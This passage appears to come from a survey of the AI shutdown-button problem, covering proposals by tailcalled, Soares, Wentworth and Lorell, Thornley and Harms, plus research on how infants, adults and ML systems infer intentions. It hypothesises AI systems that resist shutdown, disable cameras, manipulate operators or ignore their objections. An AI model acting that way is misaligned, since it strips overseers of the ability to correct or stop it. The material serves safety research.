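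Tailcalled replied that the system has no special way to detect an imposed wish and must judge by what it observes. In some training runs, the system would already have done something alarming when the designers happened to replace the operator. Locked doors would lower its score in those runs too, so training would discourage it from locking them whether or not something seemed to have caused the wish.

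Soares thought this relied too heavily on training to limit what a capable system would learn. He pointed out that people evolved a general talent for invention and a liking for sex, and combined the two to invent condoms, though evolution never rewarded them specifically for doing so. Likewise, a system that learned physics to do its ordinary work would notice that physics explained everything except its operators' wishes. When it later met operators who reacted to it normally, it could conclude that training was over. Its score would then depend on a hidden variable that no longer seemed to exist, and nobody could be sure what it would do.

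Tailcalled answered that neural networks can learn exceptions. If the system's behaviour has no effect on operators' wishes in any training run, the network will learn to expect this, even though people react normally to everything else. The system would also have little time to discover its mistake, because it should shut down soon after anyone tries to stop it. Later in the exchange, tailcalled admitted having underestimated the argument.

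The two also tried to specify what the system would have to believe for the design to work. Soares arrived at a version he could not break in thirty seconds, which he counted as progress. In this version, the system is certain that people's desire to stop it rises and falls for reasons it can't affect. Its score is *B* if that desire ever passes a certain level, and *V* otherwise. Such a system would have no incentive to deceive people about whether its goals conflict with theirs. He still doubted that the proposed training would produce this belief.

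The belief is also false, and other people could exploit it. Suppose the system thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will try to stop it in the next hour, whatever it does. A stranger offers it 100 if it sets off every alarm in the building and is still running an hour later, but it must pay 1,000 if somebody has stopped it. The system expects to gain

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.

If people would in fact respond to the alarms by stopping it nine times out of ten, the bet is worth

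0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −890.

Soares raised the problem of such bets himself, and tailcalled gave a more worrying version, in which someone offers the system $100,000 to do something very unsafe if it isn't shut down for doing so.

### Five objections to dinner

By December 2021, tailcalled had decided that Soares was right about systems that need continuing feedback, though not necessarily about the stop button. In the follow-up post, tailcalled explains why, using the example of the AI that orders food for a meetup.

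At the start of each training run, the designers secretly choose a dish the guests are supposed to have, such as pizza or chili. The simulated guests then say at various times that they want this dish and give random reasons. The system scores well if the guests get the dish. Since their remarks are its only evidence about the secret dish, it learns to listen to them and has no reason to try to change their minds.

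When the system suggests a beef chili to real guests, somebody immediately objects on ethical grounds. This could be a coincidence the first time, but if it happens several times, people are probably reacting to the suggestions. But the system learned to respect what people say because it revealed a choice made before the conversation began. If their objections are only responses to its suggestions, it learns nothing about that choice from them and has no reason left to take them into account.

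Training may barely penalise a system that stops listening in this way. Suppose that in training, a guest happens to object just after a suggestion 10% of the time. The probability of five such coincidences in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so a system that ignored its guests after the fifth objection would lose almost nothing in training. At a real meetup, however, it might start ignoring them early in the meal. Each further coincidence makes the sequence ten times less likely, so longer conversations make the problem worse.

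Tailcalled thinks the stop button may escape this problem because the system sees only a few signs of people's reactions to it before it shuts down. That argument is strongest if the system stays off or forgets what happened. If people restart it every morning and let it keep its records, it could learn over many shutdowns that its behaviour leads people to press the button. A control panel with a pause button, a speed dial and a box for comments would resemble the meetup even more closely.

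Designers could make the simulated people react more realistically, but a system trained with them might learn to manipulate their reactions. Tailcalled considered combining realistic reactions with a training method that ignored this way of raising the score, but thought the method too unpredictable to rely on.

### Is one bit easier than everything people want?

A system that responds to the operator's wish to press the button has to infer a preference, and a shutdown button was supposed to make that inference unnecessary. In a later forum discussion, one reader asked why designers couldn't just build an AI that prefers the button to be in whatever state it thinks people want. Another replied that this was basically an attempt to give the AI human values, with all the usual difficulties.

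The first reader disagreed. Human values are complicated and keep changing, so describing them takes a lot of information, but whether somebody wants to press the button at a given moment is one bit, which even a random guess has a good chance of getting right. The reader also thought that trying to press a button was probably a more natural category than human values in general, and that an AI would be likely to form it on its own while learning about the world. Finally, designers can make the system err on the side of stopping, because stopping by mistake is usually a minor nuisance, while failing to stop could be a catastrophe.

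The argument about the number of bits is the weakest of these. Whether a witness is lying is also one bit, but it can be very hard to find out. The system must also keep answering the question for as long as it runs. A system that checked every minute and decided by coin toss would stop within minutes, and one that stopped wrongly only once in 10,000 checks would still shut down about once a week.

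The point about natural categories is stronger, but it supports only a narrow version of the variable. *Stop button* sometimes describes the variable as whether a human tries to press the button and sometimes as whether a human wants to. An attempt usually involves a visible movement towards a known object, and the signs of control that football referees use would help a system recognise one. But an operator trapped under a fallen cabinet may want the system off without being able to try. To recognise her wish as well, the system would need a much better understanding of people.

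The bias towards stopping is practical, and tailcalled's formula already contains one. Suppose the operator stretches out her hand in the direction of the button 90% of the time when she wants to press it, and 2% of the time when she doesn't, because she keeps her coffee behind it. If the system sees this gesture and gets no further evidence, it does better to stop when

0.9 × 1 > 0.02 × *V*,

which is when its ordinary work is worth less than 45. In effect, the formula starts from even odds that she wants the system off and puts the chance at 98% after the gesture. If she actually wanted this on only one occasion in a thousand, an observer who knew that would put the chance at 4%.

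A system whose work was worth 100 would carry on despite the gesture, so the designers also have to choose the scale. One commenter worried that a system with a large *V* would disable anything that might make it stop before it was quite sure the press was real, such as a camera that could show a false image. Tailcalled agreed that designers have to set the sizes of the two terms by weighing how bad each kind of error would be.

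The critics in the later discussion had two further objections. The designers might define the wish incorrectly, in which case the system would reliably respond to something else. And a system whose only goal was to match the button to people's wishes would do no useful work. Designers would have to give it another goal, such as discovering facts, and it can discover more facts if it keeps running. Ensuring that the wish always outweighs that goal is difficult, and Benavoli and his co-authors later addressed this problem by giving the instruction absolute priority.

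Tailcalled's formula does not address the first objection, but it partly avoids the second because it counts the ordinary goal only in the version of events where nobody wants to press the button.

### Imagining the button instead of the person

John Wentworth and David Lorell apply a similar trick to the button itself in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. Their AI contains two subagents. One pursues the ordinary goal and calculates as though it were certain that nobody would press the button, while the other pursues a shutdown goal and calculates as though it were certain that somebody would. At each step, the two must agree on what the AI does. If they don't, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

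Because each subagent is sure which way the button will go, they can make a deal that looks excellent to both: if the button stays up, the first takes full control, and if it goes down, the second does. Until then, each can veto any action it considers worse than the default. Suppose the AI could build a helper robot, with these invented scores:

| Action | First subagent's score | Second subagent's score | Outcome |
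|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Default |
| Build a robot that ignores the button | 12 | −5 | Second subagent vetoes it |
| Build a robot that stops with the button | 10 | 1 | Both accept it |

This is a useful improvement, because Tailcalled's design did not solve the problem of delegation. Neither subagent has a reason to interfere with the button, since each believes its actions cannot change the button's position.

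One reader doubted this and described a lottery that the AI might win. Winning would make the AI much more productive but harder to shut down. The answer depends on the difference between learning that the button is unpressed and setting it to unpressed. Suppose three cases are equally likely. Somebody presses the button in the first case and nobody does in the second, and both cases are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the AI wins the lottery and controls the button, which is worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second.

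If each subagent averaged only over the cases that fitted its assumption about the button, both would prefer a plan to leave it unpressed after a win over a plan to press it. Leaving it unpressed would give the first subagent an average of (0 + 6)/2 = 3, because its average would include the win, and the second an average of 0, because its average would exclude the win. Pressing it would give them 0 and −3. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents instead average over all three cases, and in their calculations they set the button to the position they assume in each one. The first then gets an average of 2 and the second −2 under either plan, so neither gains from controlling the button.

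Under the proposal, any press of the button counts, even if it is accidental or made by a child or a burglar, so the AI does not need a model of the operator's wishes. It does need to understand "pressed" as she does, and to keep that understanding as it learns more about the world. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they leave unsolved.

This also removes some of the protection that tailcalled's design offered. In that design, B_s is high only if a person who tried to press the button could succeed, so the system has a reason to keep the button within reach. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents take the position of the button as given. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI would make no effort to keep the button working and would not particularly avoid actions that happened to kill the operators.

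The false beliefs also remain. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, jessicata noted that the AI would bet heavily that the button's position is unrelated to whether a human presses it, and could lose money to anyone who knew better. Another commenter feared that the second subagent would veto every long-term investment because it expects a shutdown before the investment can pay off. The reply was that this depends on how designers write the shutdown goal. But they have to choose that goal carefully anyway, because the second subagent will veto everything if no action scores higher than inaction.

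Giving an agent no preference about when it is shut down could avoid the need for false beliefs, but Thornley explains why this is hard to achieve. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. Under conditions that seem innocuous, making the long run even slightly better, perhaps by one extra paperclip, will lead the agent to prefer it and possibly to resist shutdown. Thornley has proposed training agents whose lack of preference survives such small improvements, much as somebody torn between two careers may still be torn when one offers slightly more pay. This approach also removes the need to recognise a wish to press the button.

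### What shutdown requires of the operator

In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, Everitt pointed to a related paper, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability, a variant of corrigibility. Corrigibility, as they use the term, requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her. They show that an agent with shutdown instructability shuts down when appropriate, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user.

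Obedience can't guarantee safety without the operator's help. If she notices only six dangerous plans in ten, a perfectly obedient system will carry out the other four. She has to pay attention, understand what she sees, be able to tell the system to stop, and do so when it would otherwise harm her. A system can undermine any of these conditions without disobeying her, for example by producing reports so long that she stops reading them.

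Tailcalled's formula has no such requirement, because the calculation of B_s assumes the attempt to press. A system that leaves the button within easy reach of a sleeping operator gets the same B_s as one that wakes her and tells her what it is about to do. The button term doesn't include keeping her informed, though the system's ordinary goal may.

The ban on inappropriate influence also needs interpretation. In another forum discussion, a commenter imagined an AI whose job is to make money for its owner. It persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. This makes the owner money, but it also gives him a strong reason never to turn the AI off. The commenter saw no clear way to tell whether this was good service or a bribe. If the owner leaves the AI running, his decision shows that he prefers running it with the stipend to stopping it and losing the stipend,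 but not whether he would have left it running if no stipend had been offered.

### Obedience as the only goal

Max Harms's June 2024 proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), is to train an AI to be corrigible and nothing else, so that it pursues other goals only to serve its operators. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argues that the only safe design for an artificial general intelligence is one that defers entirely to its operators, has no views of its own on how the world should be, and is willing to let them modify it.

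CAST offers an answer to the problem of the fact-discovering AI that keeps running because there are more facts to find. Under CAST, the AI would look for facts only because its operators had asked it to, and would have no independent goal that could conflict with an instruction to stop. Harms also thinks that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all come from one simple property. If he is right, an AI could learn that property without a separate rule for the button.

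A corrigible AI in this sense doesn't simply act on whatever it thinks people want. In one example, Max wants on Monday to be someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. A corrigible AI would follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. Suppose an operator hopes the system will soon be off for the night but has told it to finish a backup first. Tailcalled's system might detect a wish to press the button and shut down immediately, depending on how its designers had defined the wish. Harms's corrigible AI would finish the backup, or ask the operator if it was unsure.

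Harms expects existing methods to get AIs to imitate corrigible behaviour fairly well, at least in familiar settings. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he defends his approach as the most plausible way to build a superintelligence without losing control of it. His opponent, Jeremy Gillen, doubts that attempting this approach would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on a sufficiently early try.

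## How people recognise intention, in experiments

People judge one another's intentions all day, usually without effort, and a system that has to interpret a button press could learn from how they do it. Psychologists study this ability by showing an observer a short action, changing one detail, and seeing whether the observer's interpretation changes. Many of the observers are infants, because infants respond to some cues to intention before anyone can explain intentions to them.

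### Missing the button

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar toys. One was a black box with a button on top that set off a buzzer. For one group of ten children, an adult pressed the button with a small wooden stick. For another group, he tried three times and missed each time, hitting the box to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He gave no sign, in words or expression, that he had failed. The other two groups did not see him press the button or try to. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

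The children who had seen only failed attempts did what the adult had been trying to do with the toys. They could have learned little from one miss, since a person who taps a box beside its button may just want to tap the box. Three misses on different sides of the button, each followed by another try, are much harder to explain that way.

By the same reasoning, an operator who reaches for the shutdown button, hits the panel next to it and tries again shows her intention more clearly than one who hits the button the first time. An operator who accidentally presses the button with her elbow will probably pull her arm away. A log that records only when the button was pressed omits both the missed attempt and the arm being pulled away.

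A simpler explanation for the children's behaviour is that a stick that keeps landing near a button draws attention to the button, and a curious child may press it without any idea what the adult wanted. Meltzoff's second experiment counts against this. Children who watched a mechanical device trace the same movements as the adult's hand did not produce the target acts. But the device may have been so strange that they paid less attention to the toy.

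Infants also react differently to people who won't do something and people who can't. In *Unwilling Versus Unable* (2005), Tanya Behne and colleagues had an adult hand toys to infants. Sometimes she kept a toy to tease the infant or to play with it herself, and sometimes she tried to hand it over but dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away. Six-month-olds were not. The infants went without the toy in both cases, and *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, a review of this research, concludes that they were using cues to the adult's intention. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues also found that chimpanzees left the testing station earlier when a human was unwilling to give them food than when the human was unable to. But teasing and dropping look different,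 so the infants and chimpanzees might have learned to respond to the movements alone.

People sometimes say whether they meant to do something. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a study of macaques, summarises earlier work in which infants of 14 to 18 months copied actions that an adult followed with "There!" more often than actions she followed with "Whoops!" *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a set of tests for young children, includes a version of this task with a button. The experimenter flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button and says "There!" A child scores a point for copying the press but not the flap.

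A shutdown system with a microphone could use the same cue, but only for the first inference it has to make. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates the intention that guides what a person is doing now from a prior intention, which is a plan for later. An operator who says "There!" reveals that she meant to press the button, but not whether she plans to turn the system back on in ten minutes.

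Working out a third party's preferences from a failed attempt seems to be harder. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants’ Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a character helped a circle to climb a hill, or tried to help and failed. The circle then approached either the helper or another character that had hindered it. After successful help, the infants looked longer when the circle approached the hinderer, which suggests they expected it to prefer the helper. After failed help, they looked about equally long whichever character it approached.

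### Why would she use her head?

An operator carrying a tray of coffee might press a button with her elbow on purpose, but if her hands are empty, an elbow on the button is more likely to be a slip. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether infants take such constraints into account. In their 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free in one condition, while in the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands.

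When the infants got the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen the adult with free hands touched it with their heads, compared with only 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied by the blanket. The researchers argued that infants copy an odd method when the adult seems to have chosen it for a reason, which they called rational imitation. If she used her head only because her hands were busy, an infant whose own hands are free has no need to do the same.

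Later experiments have given mixed results. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the two conditions and found a similar difference. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no such difference, though they cite another successful replication.

| Experiment | Infants in these conditions | Used their heads: adult's hands free | Used their heads: adult's hands occupied |
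|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 27 | 69% | 21% |
| Replication cited by Heimann and colleagues | 34 | 65% | 24% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 28 | 71% | 29% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 63 | 46% | 46% |

The first three experiments had small groups. In Beisert and colleagues' experiment, 10 of 14 infants used their heads in one condition and 4 of 14 in the other. If one infant in each group had done the opposite, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The experiment that found no effect was the largest, but the adult in it gave no sign of being cold, so the infants may not have understood why her hands were under a blanket. In the other replication, the effect was much weaker when the adult neither spoke to the infant nor looked at them.

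Even where the difference appears, it may have nothing to do with reasons. Beisert and colleagues suspected that an adult wrapped in a blanket is such a strange sight that infants miss what she does with her head. They let another 15 infants get used to the blanket by having the adult wear it during five minutes of play beforehand. Her hands were still occupied, but 73% of these infants copied the head touch, the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. They also tried to distract infants from an adult whose hands were free by putting red smiley faces on the table. Imitation fell to 53%, but with only 15 infants this didn't differ reliably from either original condition.

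Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2011. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend forward, so the action may be easier to copy from an adult whose hands are also on the table. In their experiment, infants copied most when the adult's hands rested on the table or on two balls, and less when she held her hands in the air. Their explanation can't account for why infants who were used to the blanket copied so often, since the adult's hands weren't on the table in that case. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) also object that Paulus's results have other explanations.

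These results are weak evidence that 14-month-olds reason about constraints. The evidence is much stronger for adults, who can tell an experimenter what they think somebody is trying to do.

### Around the wall or through the gap

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) built a mathematical model of how adults infer goals and compared it with observers' judgments. Inverse planning means working backwards from a person's actions to the goal that would make those actions a sensible plan. It is the same idea as inverse reinforcement learning, used here as a theory of how people reason.

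The setting is a grid of 17 by 9 squares with a wall and up to three possible goals, marked *A*, *B* and *C*. A dot moves around the grid, and observers judge where it is going. The model makes the same judgment as follows:

1. Give every move a cost. A straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and staying put costs 1. The costs stop when the dot reaches its goal.
2. For each possible goal, work out the cheapest way to get there from every square.
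3. Assume that the dot is noisily rational at each step, with some value of β.
4. Calculate how probable the observed moves would be under each goal, multiply by how probable that goal was to begin with, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

To see what the wall contributes, suppose a row of cabinets with a gap in it runs across a control room. From the door, an operator can reach the shutdown button in 6 steps through the gap or 9 around the end of the row. The coffee machine is 8 steps away through the gap and 7 around the end. Each step has a cost of 1, β = 1, and for simplicity each route is treated as a single choice.

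| | Goes through the gap | Goes around the end |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the button | 95% | 5% |
| She wants coffee | 27% | 73% |

An observer who starts with even odds and sees her go around the end should put the chance that she wants the button at about 6%. If somebody has blocked the gap, she has to go around regardless of what she wants, so the chance stays at 50%. She takes the same walk in both cases, but it is evidence about what she wants only when she could have gone through the gap.

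People reasoned this way in the first experiment, in which 16 participants watched 99 short animations and, when the dot paused, rated how likely each goal was. If the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, they thought it less likely to be heading for *B*, because the gap was a short cut to *B*. They didn't draw that conclusion from the same movement when the wall was solid.

Baker and colleagues tested models that assumed the dot had one fixed goal, a goal that could change along the way, or a place to visit before its final goal. They also tested a simple rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest movement. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched one or more paths and predicted which way the dot would go from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation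 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. Most of the paths were simple enough for both to give the same answer, so the high correlations alone are little help in deciding which is right. The two differed when the dot's latest moves were equally consistent with *A* and *B*. If the dot had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated *A* nearly twice as likely as *B*. The rule of thumb rated them about equal because it no longer took that earlier detour into account.

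In the third experiment, people inferred that the dot had a stop to make along its route when it took a long detour, and they were more confident when it passed through the same square from several starting points. A single small detour could be an accident, but an operator who takes a long detour past the button every evening, wherever in the building she starts, probably has a reason to go there.

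No single assumption about goals did best in all three experiments. People seem to switch assumptions according to the task, and the model doesn't explain how they know when to switch. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, extended the approach to goals that concern another agent, such as helping it up a hill or getting in its way.

Besides the button press, a system watching an operator therefore needs to record what else she could have done, what prevented her from doing it, and what she did immediately afterwards.

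### Accidents and side effects

People also make systematic errors. In *It's No Accident* (2008), the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave people sentences that could describe something done on purpose or by accident, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked which it was. People who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often than people with more time. When Rosset asked people to describe the actions in their own words, they tended to describe even typical accidents, such as breaking a vase, as intentional. She concluded that we assume by default that an action is intentional and need extra effort to think of it as an accident.

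A sentence without context has no correct interpretation, so the experiment shows a tendency rather than an error rate. If the tendency carries over to real events, a colleague who glances up as an elbow hits the shutdown button will be inclined to think the operator meant to press it. That mistake may be harmless when a shutdown causes little disruption, but it is worse when people are choosing examples to teach a system what a deliberate press looks like.

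People also seem more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. In this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

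The chairman's aim is the same in both stories. Neither effect is intended under the counterfactual test that Ward and colleagues proposed, because he would start the programme whether or not it affected the environment. Yet most people call the harm intentional and the help unintentional. This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is an error. Knobe takes it to show that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Others reply that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman and because denying it would sound like an excuse. On this view, people's answers don't show what they think he was trying to do.

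The word "intentional" is a risky label for a system to learn from. Suppose an operator shuts the system down so that she can go home early, knowing that this will delete a colleague's work and not caring. Many people would probably say she deleted it intentionally. A system that assumed people want every result they bring about intentionally would then infer that she prefers the work gone, and might delete it for her next time. It would do better to learn from people's answers to a narrower question, such as whether she would still have pressed the button if that would not have deleted the work.

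### Agreeing with observers and being right about the actor

A model that matches people's judgments will match their mistakes too. In their experiments, Baker and colleagues drew each path by choosing a goal for the dot and then deciding whether it would go around the wall or through the gap. On one path, the goal was *A*, but the dot went through the gap, which was the short way to *B*. Until the dot turned, observers sensibly thought *B* the most likely goal and *A* only about half as likely. The model made the same judgment and so counted as accurate, although it was wrong about the goal. Its correlation of 0.97 with people's judgments measures how well it predicts their guesses, not how often those guesses are right.

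The correlations also use judgments averaged across observers. If half the observers were sure of *A* and half were sure of *B*, a model that assigned equal probability to the two would fit the average perfectly but match no individual observer's judgment.

The experiments also left out the hardest parts of interpreting a button press. The researchers told observers that the dot was an intelligent alien and, in the first experiment, that it was moving towards a goal, so nobody had to decide whether the movement was an action at all, as they would if someone's elbow slipped onto the button. Baker and colleagues describe a possible extension in which the observer considers whether the movement might be unintentional. The model also assumes that the dot knows exactly where the walls and goals are. This assumption fails for an operator who mistakes the shutdown button for a light switch or reacts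 to a false alarm. Baker and colleagues sketch a version that would infer beliefs along with goals, but they did not test it in these experiments.

The infant studies have a stranger version of the same problem. The adult in Meltzoff's experiment missed the button on purpose, once on each side and once too high, because the procedure required it. The children who inferred that he wanted to press it recognised the intention he was acting out, but he didn't actually have that intention. Similarly, an operator in an emergency drill may show alarm as she presses the button because the instructor has told her to, and observers could all agree that she is frightened even if she isn't.

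To measure how often observers identify an actor's goal correctly, an experimenter needs a record of the goal that doesn't come from watching the actor. For example, the experimenter could give the actor a goal in a sealed envelope and score the observers' answers against it. This would measure accuracy only for the goals the experimenter chose, so the experiment would have to include cases where the actor is threatened, misreads a label or responds to a false alarm.

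## How AI systems read human actions, in tests and in use

Researchers test how well a machine reads human actions by comparing its interpretations with observers' judgments, goals the researchers had assigned, or people's own statements of what they wanted. Reports from everyday use seldom include any of these, so it can be hard to tell which of the four inferences went wrong.

### Slips and falls on video

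In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) tried to teach programs to tell deliberate movements from accidental ones. They collected 20,338 clips from YouTube compilations of people failing at things, such as trying to jump off a raft and tripping into the sea. Paid workers marked the moment when each test clip started to go wrong, and their answers typically differed by about half a second.

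The programs' two main tasks were to classify the action in each one-second stretch of video as deliberate, accidental or changing from one to the other, and to find the moment of change.

| | Sorting stretches of video | Finding the moment, within 1 second | Finding the moment, within ¼ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human worker | – | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Best network | 64.0% | 75.9% | 46.7% |
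| Program that measures only the amount of motion | 44.0% | 50.7% | 23.1% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 25.9% | 6.8% |

The best network had already learned to recognise human activities from more than 600,000 labelled videos. It scored 75.9%, but a program that always picked the same point near the middle of the clip scored 53.1%, which makes the network's result less impressive.

This network classified 27.6% of the deliberate stretches as accidental, along with 67.4% of the accidental ones. Suppose a shutdown system used it to ignore accidental presses, its error rates stayed the same, and one press in 20 were accidental. Out of 1,000 presses, the system would ignore about 262 deliberate ones and 34 accidental ones, so nearly nine in ten of the ignored presses would be deliberate.

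Another network learned from unlabelled video by predicting how fast each clip was playing. Epstein and colleagues expected this to help because people sit down on purpose more slowly than they fall into a chair. The network sorted 61.6% of the stretches correctly, close to the best network's result. Earlier research found that slow motion also makes an action look more intentional to people. An investigator who replays an elbow hitting the shutdown button in slow motion may therefore be too quick to judge the press deliberate.

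The workers were marking failure, which isn't quite the same as a lack of intention. Some clips show people who carried out a bad plan exactly as they meant to, or who didn't know something important. A clip of a defender whose back-pass rolls into her own net would belong in the collection, though she kicked the ball on purpose. The programs' errors are therefore mostly failures of the first inference, from physical event to action, but some concern what the person was trying to do. In a sample of 270 clips, the programs did worst when something like ice underfoot or a swooping bird caused the failure, and they also had trouble when the person couldn't see a hazard or didn't understand it. An operator who mistakes the shutdown button for a light switch has a similar gap in knowledge.

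Synakowski, Feng and Martinez (2020), in *Adding Knowledge to Unsupervised Algorithms for the Recognition of Intent*, used physics instead of labelled examples. They took from Aristotle the idea that an intentional action is deliberate and chosen before it starts, and wrote four rules for a moving body:

1. If the body gains mechanical energy, it is moving itself, and the movement is intentional.
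2. If only gravity is moving the body, the movement is unintentional.
3. If a fall comes immediately after the body has moved itself, the fall is part of an intentional action, such as a jump.
4. In all other cases, the previous verdict stands. Somebody who has fallen off a cliff is not lying on the ground on purpose.

The energy in the first rule is ½*v*² + *gh* per unit of mass, where *v* is the body's speed, *h* its height and *g* the strength of gravity. A program can calculate this from the path of the body's centre of mass, without training. It classified 95% of 60 animations of moving balls correctly, compared with 78% for the best trained program. It scored 83% on 208 motion-capture recordings and 79% on 1,000 YouTube videos, about the same as the best trained programs. Half of each set was intentional, so guessing would score 50%.

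The rules fail at the first inference when something other than gravity pushes the body. A pool ball gains energy when the cue ball hits it, so the program classifies the pool ball's movement as intentional. If the program tracked an operator's arm, it would make the same mistake when a colleague knocked the arm onto the shutdown button. It would also fail at this inference if the operator's elbow landed on the button as she reached for her coffee, because her own muscles move the arm and the energy of the movement doesn't show that she meant only to reach the coffee.

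Synakowski and colleagues also label intent in a way that wouldn't suit a shutdown system. They count a fall as intentional when one person pushes another to the ground, because the push was intentional. That may describe the scene fairly, but if somebody forces the operator's hand onto the button, the system has to identify who intended the press.

All these scores date from 2019 and 2020, so they don't indicate how well the multimodal (image and text) models of 2025 and 2026 would do on the same clips.

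### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

A person's failed attempts can still reveal her goal, as they did when the adult in Meltzoff's experiment missed the button three times. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that can infer goals from failed plans.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a person's errors as errors in her planning, rather than in her individual steps as the noisily rational model does. In their model, she plans only some way ahead, heads towards whatever seems promising, and plans again when she reaches the end of her plan or something unexpected happens. Their program keeps many guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and drops those that fail to predict her moves.

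One test takes place in a maze with three gems and several locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to fetch two other keys first, and gets stuck. An agent that planned perfectly would never do this if it wanted the blue gem, so an observer who assumed perfect planning would wrongly rule that gem out. The program correctly concluded that the agent wanted the blue gem.

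In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgments, compared with 0.51 for a program that assumed noisy rationality. For example, when the agent picked up a key and then turned round to fetch another, people took the change of direction as a sign that it wanted the blue gem. The program that assumed noisy rationality still rated the yellow gem as likely, because under that assumption an agent quite often undoes its own moves by accident.

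The researchers also knew the agents' real goals, so they could check whether the programs were right. They counted how often each program's top guess was correct three quarters of the way along a path:

| | Possible goals | Model with limited planning | Noisily rational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi collecting a passenger | 3 | 67% | 86% |
| Maze with gems | 3 | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking blocks to spell a word | 5 | 91% | 96% |
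| Attack on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 100% |

The noisily rational program's judgments were less like a person's, but they were right more often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this program had the paths in advance, which saved it a great deal of calculation. It was also less confident in its correct answers in every task except the taxi.

Five people then produced their own paths through the maze and block tasks, and the limited-planning program identified their goals 79% and 73% of the time. The program treats every movement as an action and whatever the agent is trying to get as what the agent wants, so its errors are failures of the second inference, from action to intention. It also chooses from a fixed list of goals, so if an operator walked across the control room to do something that wasn't on the list, the program would still assign her one of the listed goals.

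### Helping somebody build a house

An assistant has to act while it is still unsure of a person's goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained one to help people build houses in the block-building video game Minecraft. The player sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the player's moves. This is an assistance game, in which the player and the assistant share a score but only the player knows the goal. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer.

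Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each wrong one costs 1 point. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in a certain place with probability *p*, placing it is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points on average. Below one half, the assistant does better to wait and watch the player.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant by standard trial and error. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the player from placing blocks in order to place them itself. Such an assistant could infer the player's goal perfectly and still fail at the fourth inference, from preference to response.

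AssistanceZero separates prediction from decision. One part of its network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another estimates what the player will do next. The program uses both estimates to simulate possible moves, with a search method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, and then picks a move. With the same simulated player, it built 27% of the house and cut the player's block moves from 200 to 158.

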